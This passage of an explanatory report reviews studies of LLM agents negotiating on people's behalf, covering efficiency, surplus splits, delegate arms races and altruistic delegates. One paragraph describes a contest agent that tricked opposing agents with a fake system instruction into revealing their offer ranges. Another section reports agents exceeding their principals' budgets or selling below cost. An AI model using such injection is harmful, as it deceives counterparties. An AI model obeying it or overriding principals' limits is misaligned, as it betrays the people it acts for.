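Such a contract can badly hurt one principal while hardly affecting the joint gain. If the retailer pays $5,000 for 80 units that will bring in about $4,560, it loses $440, but the two firms together still gain the full $2,161. The baseline models' 91% efficiency is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone should let them sign contracts. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for both sides, which ordinary software can do.

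### The split depends on the model and its role

When both agents ran on the same model, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu also paired the flagships with each other. Their results can be combined into one table of the buyer's share:

| Seller's agent | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer uses Qwen3-Max |
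|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Against any given seller, Qwen got the buyer a larger share than Gemini did. Liang and Xu nevertheless describe Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairs because its average share as a buyer was the highest, at 67%. That average includes negotiations with Qwen, the weakest seller, which Qwen's own mixed-pair average excludes. A retailer would therefore do best with Qwen, and a manufacturer with GPT-5.2 or Gemini. In the table, Qwen drove the hardest bargains as a buyer and the softest as a seller, so it is hard to call any of the three models a tough or soft bargainer in general.

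Qwen's weakness as a seller also reduced the joint gain. Efficiency before delay was 92% when Qwen sold to GPT-5.2 and 94% when it sold to Gemini, compared with more than 98% when either sold to Qwen.

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got more of the surplus as both buyer and seller. As a seller, GPT-5-mini gave up 42% of the surplus to a copy of itself and 52% to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 gave up 38% to a copy of itself and 35% to GPT-5-mini.

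### Patience as a line in the prompt

The discount factors also affect the split, because a side that loses less by waiting can hold out for more. The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out the exact division in 1982 for two bargainers with no private information and no limit on rounds. Let *b* be the buyer's share when the buyer makes the offer, and *s* the seller's share when the seller does. Their discount factors are δ_B and δ_S. The buyer has to offer the seller what the seller could get by waiting one round, which is worth δ_S · *s* now. The seller faces the same problem in reverse, so

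*b* = 1 − δ_S · *s* and *s* = 1 − δ_B · *b*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*b* = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B · δ_S)

If the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, a buyer who makes the first offer gets 0.6/0.64, or 94%, of the joint gain. If the factors are reversed, the buyer gets only 16%.

In Liang and Xu's own benchmark, which allows for private information and averages over who makes the first offer, the buyer gets about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second. The LLM agents' results moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an equal split, with the buyer getting 71% and 40%.

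Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split, which is only about 14% of the total variation between deals. Their calculation covered patience, the level of demand, who opened and the model's tier, which together explained 15% of the total. It left out the provider, which made a large difference in the table above.

A firm that uses an LLM agent can put any discount factor in the prompt, regardless of its own cost of delay. Liang and Xu tested whether this form of strategic delegation is profitable. When a principal's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine buyer models did better on average with a lower number in the prompt, but no seller model did. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine seller models earned more with 0.9 in the prompt.

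These tests changed one side's prompt at a time and gave the other agent the number. In practice, an opponent might not believe it. If both firms claimed to be very patient, neither would gain an advantage, and their agents would probably take longer to agree. The agents needed the most rounds when both factors were 0.9.

### People, language models and a trading program

Liang and Xu didn't have people negotiate the same contract, but a comparison with people exists for a simpler game in which three players trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value for each of the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar.

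Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ana gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and he gains $2. Three players take turns proposing such trades, and the other two can accept or decline. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals, and each player keeps what they have gained. The maximum joint gain for a group is the most that a planner who knew every player's chip values could achieve without leaving anyone worse off than at the start.

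Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play this game, then had AI players play it from the same starting positions. All three players in a group were of the same kind. With three colours, people reached 59% of the maximum and GPT-4o reached 62%, a negligible difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 42–45%, depending on the number of colours. The best results, 74–80%, came from a program written for this game.

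This program is a *Bayesian agent*, which keeps a list of the values the other players might have and updates how likely each one is after every response. If Ben declines an offer of four green chips for four blue ones, the program rules out the values at which he would have gained from that swap. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, after accounting for the chance of a refusal. When someone else proposes a trade, it accepts if the trade would leave it better off.

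The program's offers were greedy, and the other players often refused them. Even so, three such programs created more surplus than three people or three LLMs. One likely reason is that the programs, like Gode and Sunder's random traders, never trade at a loss, so every completed trade adds to the total. The LLM agents sometimes proposed trades that lost them money, giving as many as five chips for one. Their partners readily accepted, which left the agents without the chips for better trades later. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but often isn't the swap that would gain the most.

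So the players that gave the least weight to fairness produced the largest joint gain. As with the random traders, the gain was large partly because none of the programs held out for a better offer, even though holding out might have served its principal better. The LLMs in this comparison date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would trade.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

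Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave people an AI assistant for the same game. Their 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of assistance in each:

- The *advisor* recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

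All three ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash with nearly the same prompt. Players decided at each turn whether to use the assistant, and the other players couldn't see that choice. Nobody was told that the AI usually traded better than people.

| Available assistance | Group's share of the maximum | Players who used it for at least one proposal | Players who preferred it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier participants) | 53.7% | – | 21% |
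| Advisor | 54.3% | 72% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 62% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 65% | 19% |

Access to the delegate raised the joint gain by 8.4 points, or about 16%, but the evidence is only suggestive. If the delegate had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for the three kinds of assistance that Zhu and colleagues tested. The other two, the advisor and the coach, made no clear difference.

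The comparison group also adds some uncertainty because it consists of Qian and colleagues' earlier participants, not people assigned to play without AI in the same experiment. Zhu and colleagues give its size as 72 groups, but the 53.7% figure appears to match Qian and colleagues' four-colour game, which only 24 of those 72 groups played.

When the delegate was available, players used it for only 49% of their proposals and 26% of their responses to others. Zhu and colleagues argue that people made the AI's offers worse whenever they could. In the advisor games, players changed 29% of the offers they requested, and more often made the trade smaller than larger. In the coach games, only 31% revised their own offer after receiving comments.

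This explanation is plausible, but the design can't fully confirm it. The model took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice, while the delegate acted on its own. The delegate's advantage over the advisor also came from both about 9% more completed trades and about 9% more surplus per trade. Finally, groups of three AI agents reached 59.5% in a simulation. If human interference were the main problem, these groups should have done better than groups in which people still made half the proposals.

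In the delegate games, players who never used the AI for a proposal gained 21.6% more than the average player in the human-only games, and slightly more than players who used the delegate. If this benefit is real, loyal delegates can help people who don't have one by proposing trades that others would have missed.

However, the difference is not significant after the same correction (16%). Zhu and colleagues also warn that good bargainers may have been more likely to play without help. In the advisor games, players who didn't use the AI did no better than the human-only average, even though AI offers led to about as many good trades there.

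### What it costs to be seen as AI

Players in that experiment didn't know when they were dealing with an AI. In many real negotiations, people would know or at least suspect it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of this knowledge by having people make every decision and labelling some of the participants as AI. Participants saw each other's labels but not their own, so a label could affect the outcome only through how others responded to it.

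The study covers 2,234 people in 776 groups. Three players had to divide 12 points, and any two of them could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 the others earned. About 29% of this gap arose because the others left them out of more deals, and the remaining 71% came from worse terms in the deals they joined. For example, when players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers gave 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. The gap appeared even in deals that all three players accepted.

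Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI players were independent agents, and others that they might be acting for a person. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second, which is no clear difference, though the data can't rule out that acting for a person helps a little. People may therefore treat a delegate worse even when they know a person might bear the cost.

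The joint gain hardly changed. The mixed groups contained about as many players labelled AI as human, so their average was about £0.80 per player, compared with £0.805 in groups where everyone appeared human. The labels changed how much each player got but hardly affected the total. Groups where everyone appeared to be AI earned slightly less, £0.768 per player.

The penalty could still matter to someone deciding whether to use a delegate. Access to a delegate raised the average player's gain in the chip game by about 16%, but the 18% penalty would have cancelled that out if others had known about the AI and the penalty had applied. The two games are too different for an exact comparison, but early adopters may well lose more from being known to use AI than they gain from better offers. Once everyone has a delegate, nobody can be singled out for having one, and the all-AI groups earned only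 5% less than the all-human ones.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Comparison | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu, before delay | First-best | None | 4.6% lower |
| Liang and Xu, after delay | First-best | Per round | 33.8% lower |
| Qian and colleagues, GPT-4o | People | None, but only nine offers | 62% against 59% |
| Zhu and colleagues, delegate | People | None, but only nine offers | 62.1% against 53.7% |
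| Godazgar and colleagues, AI label | People labelled as human | Per second | Total about the same in mixed groups, AI-labelled players earn 18% less |

Most of the disagreement is about what to compare AI delegates with. Groups with a delegate in the chip game missed 38% of the possible surplus, far more than Liang and Xu's agents did before counting delay. The chip study still favours AI because people on their own missed 46%. The chip game is also harder, since three players have nine attempts to find the right swaps among several colours, while the two agents in the supply contract had up to ten attempts to find one good quantity.

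These comparisons also didn't include the strongest human negotiators. Zhu and colleagues' participants had just learned the game and earned an average bonus of $4.50. A professional buyer with a large contract at stake would probably prepare better, leaving a delegate less room to improve on the result. Liang and Xu cite laboratory experiments in which people with private information usually agreed without much delay. An LLM agent might therefore add little to a simple supply contract between experienced negotiators, and more to the thousands of small contracts that nobody has time to negotiate.

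Rare mistakes also matter more when the stakes are higher. A bad swap in the chip game costs the agent's principal a dollar or two, but the same mistake in a supply contract can cost hundreds. A firm that automates thousands of contracts will repeat it.

Finally, the unit a study uses to penalise delay can favour one side. Liang and Xu penalise each round, so three quick offers from an LLM incur the same penalty as three offers that take people a week. In the chip game, the AI answered in about 11 seconds, while people had up to a minute. If that game had penalised each second of delay, as Godazgar and colleagues did, the delegate would probably have had a larger advantage.

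## Who gains and who loses when some delegates are better than others?

In the supply-contract experiment, Liang and Xu gave every agent the same basic prompt, yet the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. This difference affects how much the buyer and the supplier each gain, but doesn't by itself change their combined gain.

### When a better bargain is only a transfer

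Suppose again that Ana would sell her bicycle for 720 euros and Ben would pay up to 900. If Ana's delegate is the better bargainer, the delegates might agree on 870 euros, so Ana gains 150 euros and Ben gains 30. If Ben's delegate is better, they might agree on 750, so Ana gains 30 and Ben gains 150. The total surplus is 180 euros either way, so efficiency is 100%. Economists call the 120 euros between the two prices a *transfer*.

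A better bargainer reduces the total surplus if it risks the deal to get a larger share. Suppose a tougher delegate gets Ana 60% of the surplus instead of half, but one negotiation in ten fails. Her average share rises to 54%, Ben's falls to 36%, and the remaining 10% is lost. A delegate loyal to Ana would accept this because it doesn't count what Ben loses. Ana would be better off with the tougher delegate as long as fewer than one negotiation in six failed.

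A weak delegate can also pay too much. Overpaying only transfers money from the buyer to the seller, unless the goods are worth more to the seller than to the buyer. It was only a transfer for most retailers whose agents overpaid in the supply-contract experiment. But if Ana's lowest price were 920 euros and Ben valued the goods at 900, a sale at 950 would give her 30 euros and cost him 50, leaving them 20 euros worse off together.

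### An arms race between delegates

Principals can also waste money on better delegates whose advantages cancel out. Suppose a basic delegate is free and an advanced one costs 15 euros per deal. Two equally good delegates split the 180 euros equally, while an advanced delegate that faces a basic one moves 25 euros from the other principal to its own. After paying for the delegates, Ana and Ben gain:

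| | Ben's delegate is basic | Ben's delegate is advanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's delegate is basic** | Ana 90, Ben 90 | Ana 65, Ben 100 |
| **Ana's delegate is advanced** | Ana 100, Ben 65 | Ana 75, Ben 75 |

Ana and Ben each do better with the advanced delegate, whatever the other does. Each therefore pays 15 euros for one, and they agree on the same price as before. Together they keep 150 of the 180 euros, or 83%. If only one of them gave up the advanced delegate, that person would save 15 euros but lose 25 on the price.

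The other 30 euros are a real cost if they pay for electricity and chips. If they are profit for the company that sells the delegates, they are another transfer, this time to someone outside the deal. That company could charge up to 25 euros per delegate before its customers stopped buying, and at that price it would collect 50 of the 180 euros.

The spending can be worthwhile if advanced delegates also complete deals that basic ones would miss. If basic delegates missed one such deal in four, Ana and Ben would gain only 135 euros on average, less than the 150 they would gain with two advanced delegates. Spending on other advantages is harder to justify. In the Magentic Marketplace, most models favoured the first offer they received, so businesses could spend heavily on replying faster without any customer getting a better meal.

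### Project Deal: a market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the advantage of a better delegate. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude first asked each participant what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Each participant had a budget of 100 dollars, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales.

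Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, an all-Opus one where participants exchanged the goods their agents had traded. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

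| | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | How often chance alone would produce a difference this large |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per participant** | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| **Chance that a listed item sells** | +6.6 points | 5.7% |
| **Price of an item when selling** | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| **Price of an item when buying** | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| **Satisfaction with a deal (1–7)** | +0.22 | 38% |

The price differences are large compared with the average price of about $20. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35.

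Anthropic notes that the estimates may overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better ones. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this raw comparison is even less reliable because the averages cover different items.

On these estimates, most of the benefit would disappear if everyone upgraded. An item would sell for only 23 cents more between two Opus delegates than between two Haiku delegates. If an upgrade cost a dollar per item, buyers and sellers would each have a reason to pay for it, and together they would spend two dollars per item to move the price by 23 cents.

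The extra deals could still make the upgrade worthwhile for the group, but only if Opus users didn't take them from Haiku users. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real all-Opus market had 186 and the other three averaged 199, so there is no sign that it produced more trade. This is weak evidence, since one of the other three was also all-Opus.

### People did not notice the worse deals

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

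Someone who sells a bike for $38 may not realize that their delegate is weak, because they don't see the $65 that another agent would have got, and $38 may well be more than they expected. People who can't tell that their delegate is weak have no reason to replace it, so competition between AI providers may do little to help them.

Participants' instructions made less difference than the model. Some asked their agent to be nice to colleagues, while others told it to make low opening offers and bargain hard. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for this, the difference was only about a dollar and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold.

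Project Deal shows how the agents divided the gains from trade, but not how much of the maximum possible gain they achieved. To calculate that maximum, Anthropic would have needed to know what each of the 69 participants would pay for each of the 500 or more items. A fairly priced purchase may also not be useful to the buyer. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned, which suited his taste, but a second one was probably worth less to him.

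The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues using money they had been given. They had little reason to deceive one another or to spend hours improving their agents. In a market with professional sellers, the gap between strong and weak agents could be larger.

### How much a weak agent costs its principal

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of models on more expensive goods. They collected 100 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and used 50 in the main experiment. The seller's agent knew the retail price and the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its principal's budget, and was told to get the lowest price it could.

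Nine models each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For each product, the buyer's budget took five values: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. Negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

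To measure the cost of a weak agent, Zhu, Sun and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared seven pairings on the 39 negotiations that all of them had completed:

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
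| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Every pairing completed these deals, so the differences are only transfers between buyer and seller. A weak agent costs a seller much more than it costs a buyer. The last three results, which Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe as sellers earning 7–14% less, are reductions in price, and profit can fall much further. If a shop buys an item for 80 dollars and sells it for 86 instead of 100, its revenue falls by 14% and its profit by 70%. The average payments, of more than a million dollars, mostly reflect the price of homes.

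The agents that bargained hardest did not always earn the most. Overall, o3 was the strongest bargainer. It got the largest discounts as a buyer and was among the best at keeping prices high as a seller. But it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, including those where the buyer could easily afford the item. GPT-4.1 got good prices and made more sales, and it earned the highest total profit, 13.3 times GPT-3.5's. When o3 missed a deal in which the buyer could pay more than the seller's cost, both sides lost out on a gain.

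### Overspending and bad deals

Some agents also broke their principals' limits. Buying agents went over budget in 11.8% of cases with Qwen2.5-7B, 6.3% with GPT-3.5 and 4.8% with Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.4–3.0% for the other six models. Selling agents agreed to prices below cost in 7.9% of cases with Qwen2.5-7B and 5.8% with GPT-3.5, but in only 0.3% with o4-mini. When the budget was at or above the retail price, no model exceeded it.

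The lowest budget, 80% of the wholesale cost, tested whether agents could walk away, since any deal had to break the buyer's budget, the seller's cost limit or both. If the budget is the most the item is worth to the buyer, every such deal destroys surplus equal to 20% of the cost, whatever the price. But a budget can also be just the money a buyer has available, and the item may be worth more to them than that. The rates therefore measure how often agents disobeyed, and not all of those deals were necessarily losses to buyer and seller combined.

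Buyers' agents accepted offers sooner when they had more to spend, and the average discount was nearly 9 points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the listed retail price, though the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did this. A richer principal can therefore get a worse deal from the same delegate, although stating a lower budget in the prompt would partly fix this.

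All nine models are older than those in Project Deal, so current agents probably break limits less often. The transfers could persist even if all agents improve, because they depend on the difference between the two sides' agents. In a separate test with six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models got better prices in both roles.

### When people write their own agents' instructions

Two principals can also get different results from the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal between those prices created a surplus of $4,000.

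Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on the surplus their agents captured, so everyone had the same goal. Other participants negotiated the same sale themselves in real time, also over several rounds of offers.

Even when agents ran on the same model, their results varied at least as much as those of people bargaining for themselves. Differences between the prompts explained about 63% of the variation, while participants' measured traits, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17%. Better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and finds that it varies with people's characteristics.

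People who bargain well themselves don't necessarily write good instructions for an agent. In notes on a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that the gap between men and women reversed when agents bargained for them. The agents didn't know their principals' gender, so the difference must have come from the prompts.

Bronevetsky also notes that people most often split the surplus equally, while the agents' results vary widely. People may have split it equally because they thought that was fair, even when one of them could have got more. An agent instructed to capture as much surplus as possible has no such reason to stop at half.

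A wide spread in payoffs between delegates doesn't show how much surplus was lost. Consider a seller who would accept $18,000 for a car that the buyer values at $22,000. If the seller's agent sells at $18,000, it gains nothing, but the buyer gets the full $4,000 of surplus and efficiency is 100%. The agent also gains nothing if the talks fail, but in that case neither side gets any of the $4,000.

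### Warm agents reach more deals, tough ones get better terms

In a much larger competition, the style of the instructions affected both how agents split the value and how many deals they reached. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The prompts produced 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. Some negotiations were only about the price of a chair or table, while others covered several terms of a rental agreement or job contract.

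When a deal has several terms, negotiators can create value as well as divide it. If moving in a week early is worth 300 euros to a tenant and costs the landlord 100, an early move for an extra 200 euros leaves each 100 euros better off.

Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pushing for one's own). Warmer agents earned more for their principals and created more joint value because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points, and warmth had no significant effect on joint value. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations were longer, and long negotiations failed more often.

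MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. One agent had instructions to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it captured little value. Another was friendly entirely out of self-interest, with instructions to act like a therapist, build rapport and use what it learned to get as much as possible. It did well at reaching deals, creating joint value and claiming a large share.

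These results are associations, because participants chose their own prompts and people who write warm prompts may also write prompts that are better in other ways. The competition also rewarded agents for leaving their opponents satisfied, which gave participants a reason to make their agents warm. Each negotiation was separate, so agents couldn't gain or lose a reputation.

### Skills that create value and skills that take it

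The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations had instructions to prepare before each one. It worked out its own priorities, the other side's likely priorities and when it should walk away. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, and opposing agents gave it the second-highest satisfaction score. If everyone's agent prepared like this, the benefits wouldn't cancel out as they do in the arms race, because better preparation helps both sides find useful exchanges.

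Another agent took value by exploiting a weakness of language models. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the final one, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. It then used the answers to bargain. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction.

Such a trick can raise efficiency. In the earlier example where Ana would sell for 400 euros, her delegate didn't know Ben's limit, so it asked for 800 and lost the deal whenever his limit was between 400 and 800. If it could trick Ben's delegate into revealing his limit, it would ask for just under that amount and complete every worthwhile deal. Efficiency would rise from 75% to 100%. Ana's average gain would double from 133 to 267 euros, while Ben's would fall from 67 euros to almost nothing.

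This would work only while Ben trusted his delegate with his limit. If he expected a leak, he would give the delegate a lower figure, and the two sides would again miss good deals. They would also enter another arms race, paying for protection against such tricks.

### Does delegation even out bargaining skill?

AI delegates could make negotiation more equal, because a shy or inexperienced person can use the same model as a professional negotiator. People without a delegate may also benefit when others use one. In the chip-trading game, players who had access to AI but never used it for a proposal gained more than players in earlier groups without AI, although Zhu, Thain and colleagues could not rule out chance.

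However, Imas and colleagues found that people using the same model still get unequal results when they write their own prompts. Theirs is also the only one of these four bargaining studies that includes a comparison with human bargaining. Project Deal and *The Automated but Risky Game* show that weaker agents get worse prices, but not whether this gap is wider than the gap between people who haggle for themselves.

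The studies seem to disagree about what causes the gaps. In Project Deal, the model mattered more than aggressive instructions. In the used-car experiment, prompts mattered and better models made little difference. The studies' designs probably explain much of this. Project Deal based its agents' instructions on interviews conducted by Claude, so participants didn't need to be good at writing prompts, and Anthropic tested only whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining. Imas and colleagues had people write a whole strategy themselves. A service that interviews its users could therefore reduce the advantage of people who write good prompts, but people who can afford a better model would keep their advantage.

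Advantages from prompts may be easier to equalise than advantages from human skill, because a good prompt can be copied for free, while learning to negotiate takes years. If everyone copied the best prompt, the transfers would shrink without anyone paying for an upgrade. But some people would first have to realise that their prompt was costing them money, and the participants in Project Deal couldn't tell which of their agents had done worse.

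Delegation can also make a small disadvantage matter more often. A person who haggles badly over a car does so every few years, but a weak agent can handle every purchase and repeat the same mistake each time. Giving everyone some kind of agent is therefore not enough to equalise bargaining, and could widen gaps considerably if better models remain expensive. Project Deal can't show who would buy the better models, because Anthropic assigned models at random.

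## Would delegates that also care about the other side do better?

If loyalty causes part of the loss, developers could build delegates that are not fully loyal. Suppose each delegate counts its own principal's costs in full and adds a fraction β of the costs it causes others. A loyal delegate has β = 0, and a delegate with β = 1 counts everyone equally. Here, a *caring* delegate is any delegate with β above 0.

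In Ana and Ben's case, delegates that also care about the other patient do better if they care enough. Holding several slots shortens a delegate's own patient's wait by one day and lengthens the other patient's by three, so a delegate that gives the other patient's wait a weight of β holds only one slot if 3β is greater than 1. The loss disappears if both delegates' weights are above one third, and nothing changes if both are below it.

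### A little concern goes a long way on the roads

On Pigou's two roads, the improvement is gradual. A trip on the congestible road takes *x* hours and delays others by another *x* hours in total, so a caring app treats it as if it took (1 + β)*x* hours and prefers the other road once this exceeds one hour. In equilibrium, the share of drivers on the congestible road is

*x* = 1/(1 + β)

| Weight on others (β) | Drivers on the congestible road | Average trip (minutes) | Loss removed |
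|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55.0 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 50.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 | 100% |

Small weights help so much because the first drivers to leave the full road lose almost no time themselves and save the others the most. The effect is even larger when delays rise steeply with traffic. If the congestible road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, a weight of 0.1 cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 32, compared with 17 under the planner.

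Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) prove in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that concern also lowers the worst-case limit when there are many small drivers. With linear delays, the limit is 4/(3 + 2β − β²), which falls from 4/3 for loyal apps to 1.07 at a weight of one half and 1 at full weight. For a broad class of steeper delays, the limit is 1/β, so a weight of one half guarantees at most twice the planner's total delay, while loyal apps have no such guarantee.

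Chen and colleagues also point out that a caring driver behaves like one who pays a toll for delaying others. Caring requires no toll collection, but nobody can enforce it.

### Why separate altruists are not one planner

Suppose one doctor can run a clinic on either Monday or Tuesday, and a second doctor can only work on Monday. The first has chosen Monday, so the second would add nothing by coming in and stays at home. If only the first doctor switched to Tuesday, the clinic would still open just once a week. Even if both doctors care only about the patients, neither can improve the result alone, although the clinic could open twice a week if both changed their plans.

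This is a version of an example from Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. They prove that in a class of such games, where each extra contribution adds less to the total, the limit is 2 however much the players care about one another. Unlike a planner, who can change several choices at once, a delegate can change only its own.

Delegates that care about others can even stay in a bad equilibrium that loyal delegates would leave. In the earlier example, where ten users share the cost of a link, loyal delegates can get stuck on a link that costs ten times as much as the alternative. Suppose the expensive link costs 20 and the cheap one costs 1. If all ten users are on the expensive link, each pays 2. A loyal delegate would switch so that its user pays only 1. But the other nine would then have to cover the full 20, which is 2 more than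 they paid before. A delegate that gives others' costs half weight counts this as a loss of 1, which cancels its own user's saving, so it has no reason to switch. Delegates that weigh everyone's costs equally can get stuck on a link of any price, because a user who leaves adds the cost of a second link to the total.

The same thing can happen with congestion. The three delivery firms from the earlier example can each take a short or a long round. Now suppose each van adds 20 minutes, not 10, to the wait of every van at bays A, B and C, and still 10 minutes at D, E and F. If all three firms take the long round, each waits 90 minutes. If firm 1 alone takes its short round, the waits become:

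| | All take the long round | Firm 1 switches alone | All take the short round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| **Firm 2** | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| **Firm 3** | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| **Total** | 270 | 270 | 90 |

A loyal delegate for firm 1 would switch to save 10 minutes. Firm 2's delegate would then gain by switching too, then firm 3's, and all three would reach the planner's result. A delegate that counts everyone equally has no reason to make the first switch, because firm 3 loses exactly what firm 1 gains. If the vans added 19 minutes instead of 20, the first switch would make the total slightly worse. Three such delegates can therefore remain at three times the planner's total.

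No game of this kind with linear delays has a higher ratio. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, derived the limit, which in Chen and colleagues' notation is (5 + 4β)/(2 + β). It rises from 5/2 when all the players are loyal to 3 when they count everyone equally. Whether concern raises or lowers the limit depends on the kind of game:

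| Worst equilibrium compared with the planner | All loyal | Half weight on others | Full weight on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small drivers, linear delays | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Few large players, linear delays | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3 |
| Few large players who each choose one road from the same set, linear delays | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Ten users who share the cost of links | 10 | 20 | No limit |

The third row assumes that each player settles on one road. If players choose at random, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any level of concern.

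The best equilibrium improves as players care more about each other. For a few large players with linear delays, Chen and colleagues show that its total delay is at most 2/(1 + β) times the planner's, where β measures how much the players care. When β is 1, the two totals are equal, because no single switch can improve on the lowest possible total. Caring delegates would follow a platform's recommendation to choose the planner's solution, even when loyal delegates would abandon it. Without a recommendation, caring delegates may do worse than loyal ones.

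### Loyal drivers can fill the space that others leave

So far, we have assumed that all delegates care equally about the other side. In practice, some would care and others would not. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) notes that adding altruists to a selfish population can make congestion worse on some networks.

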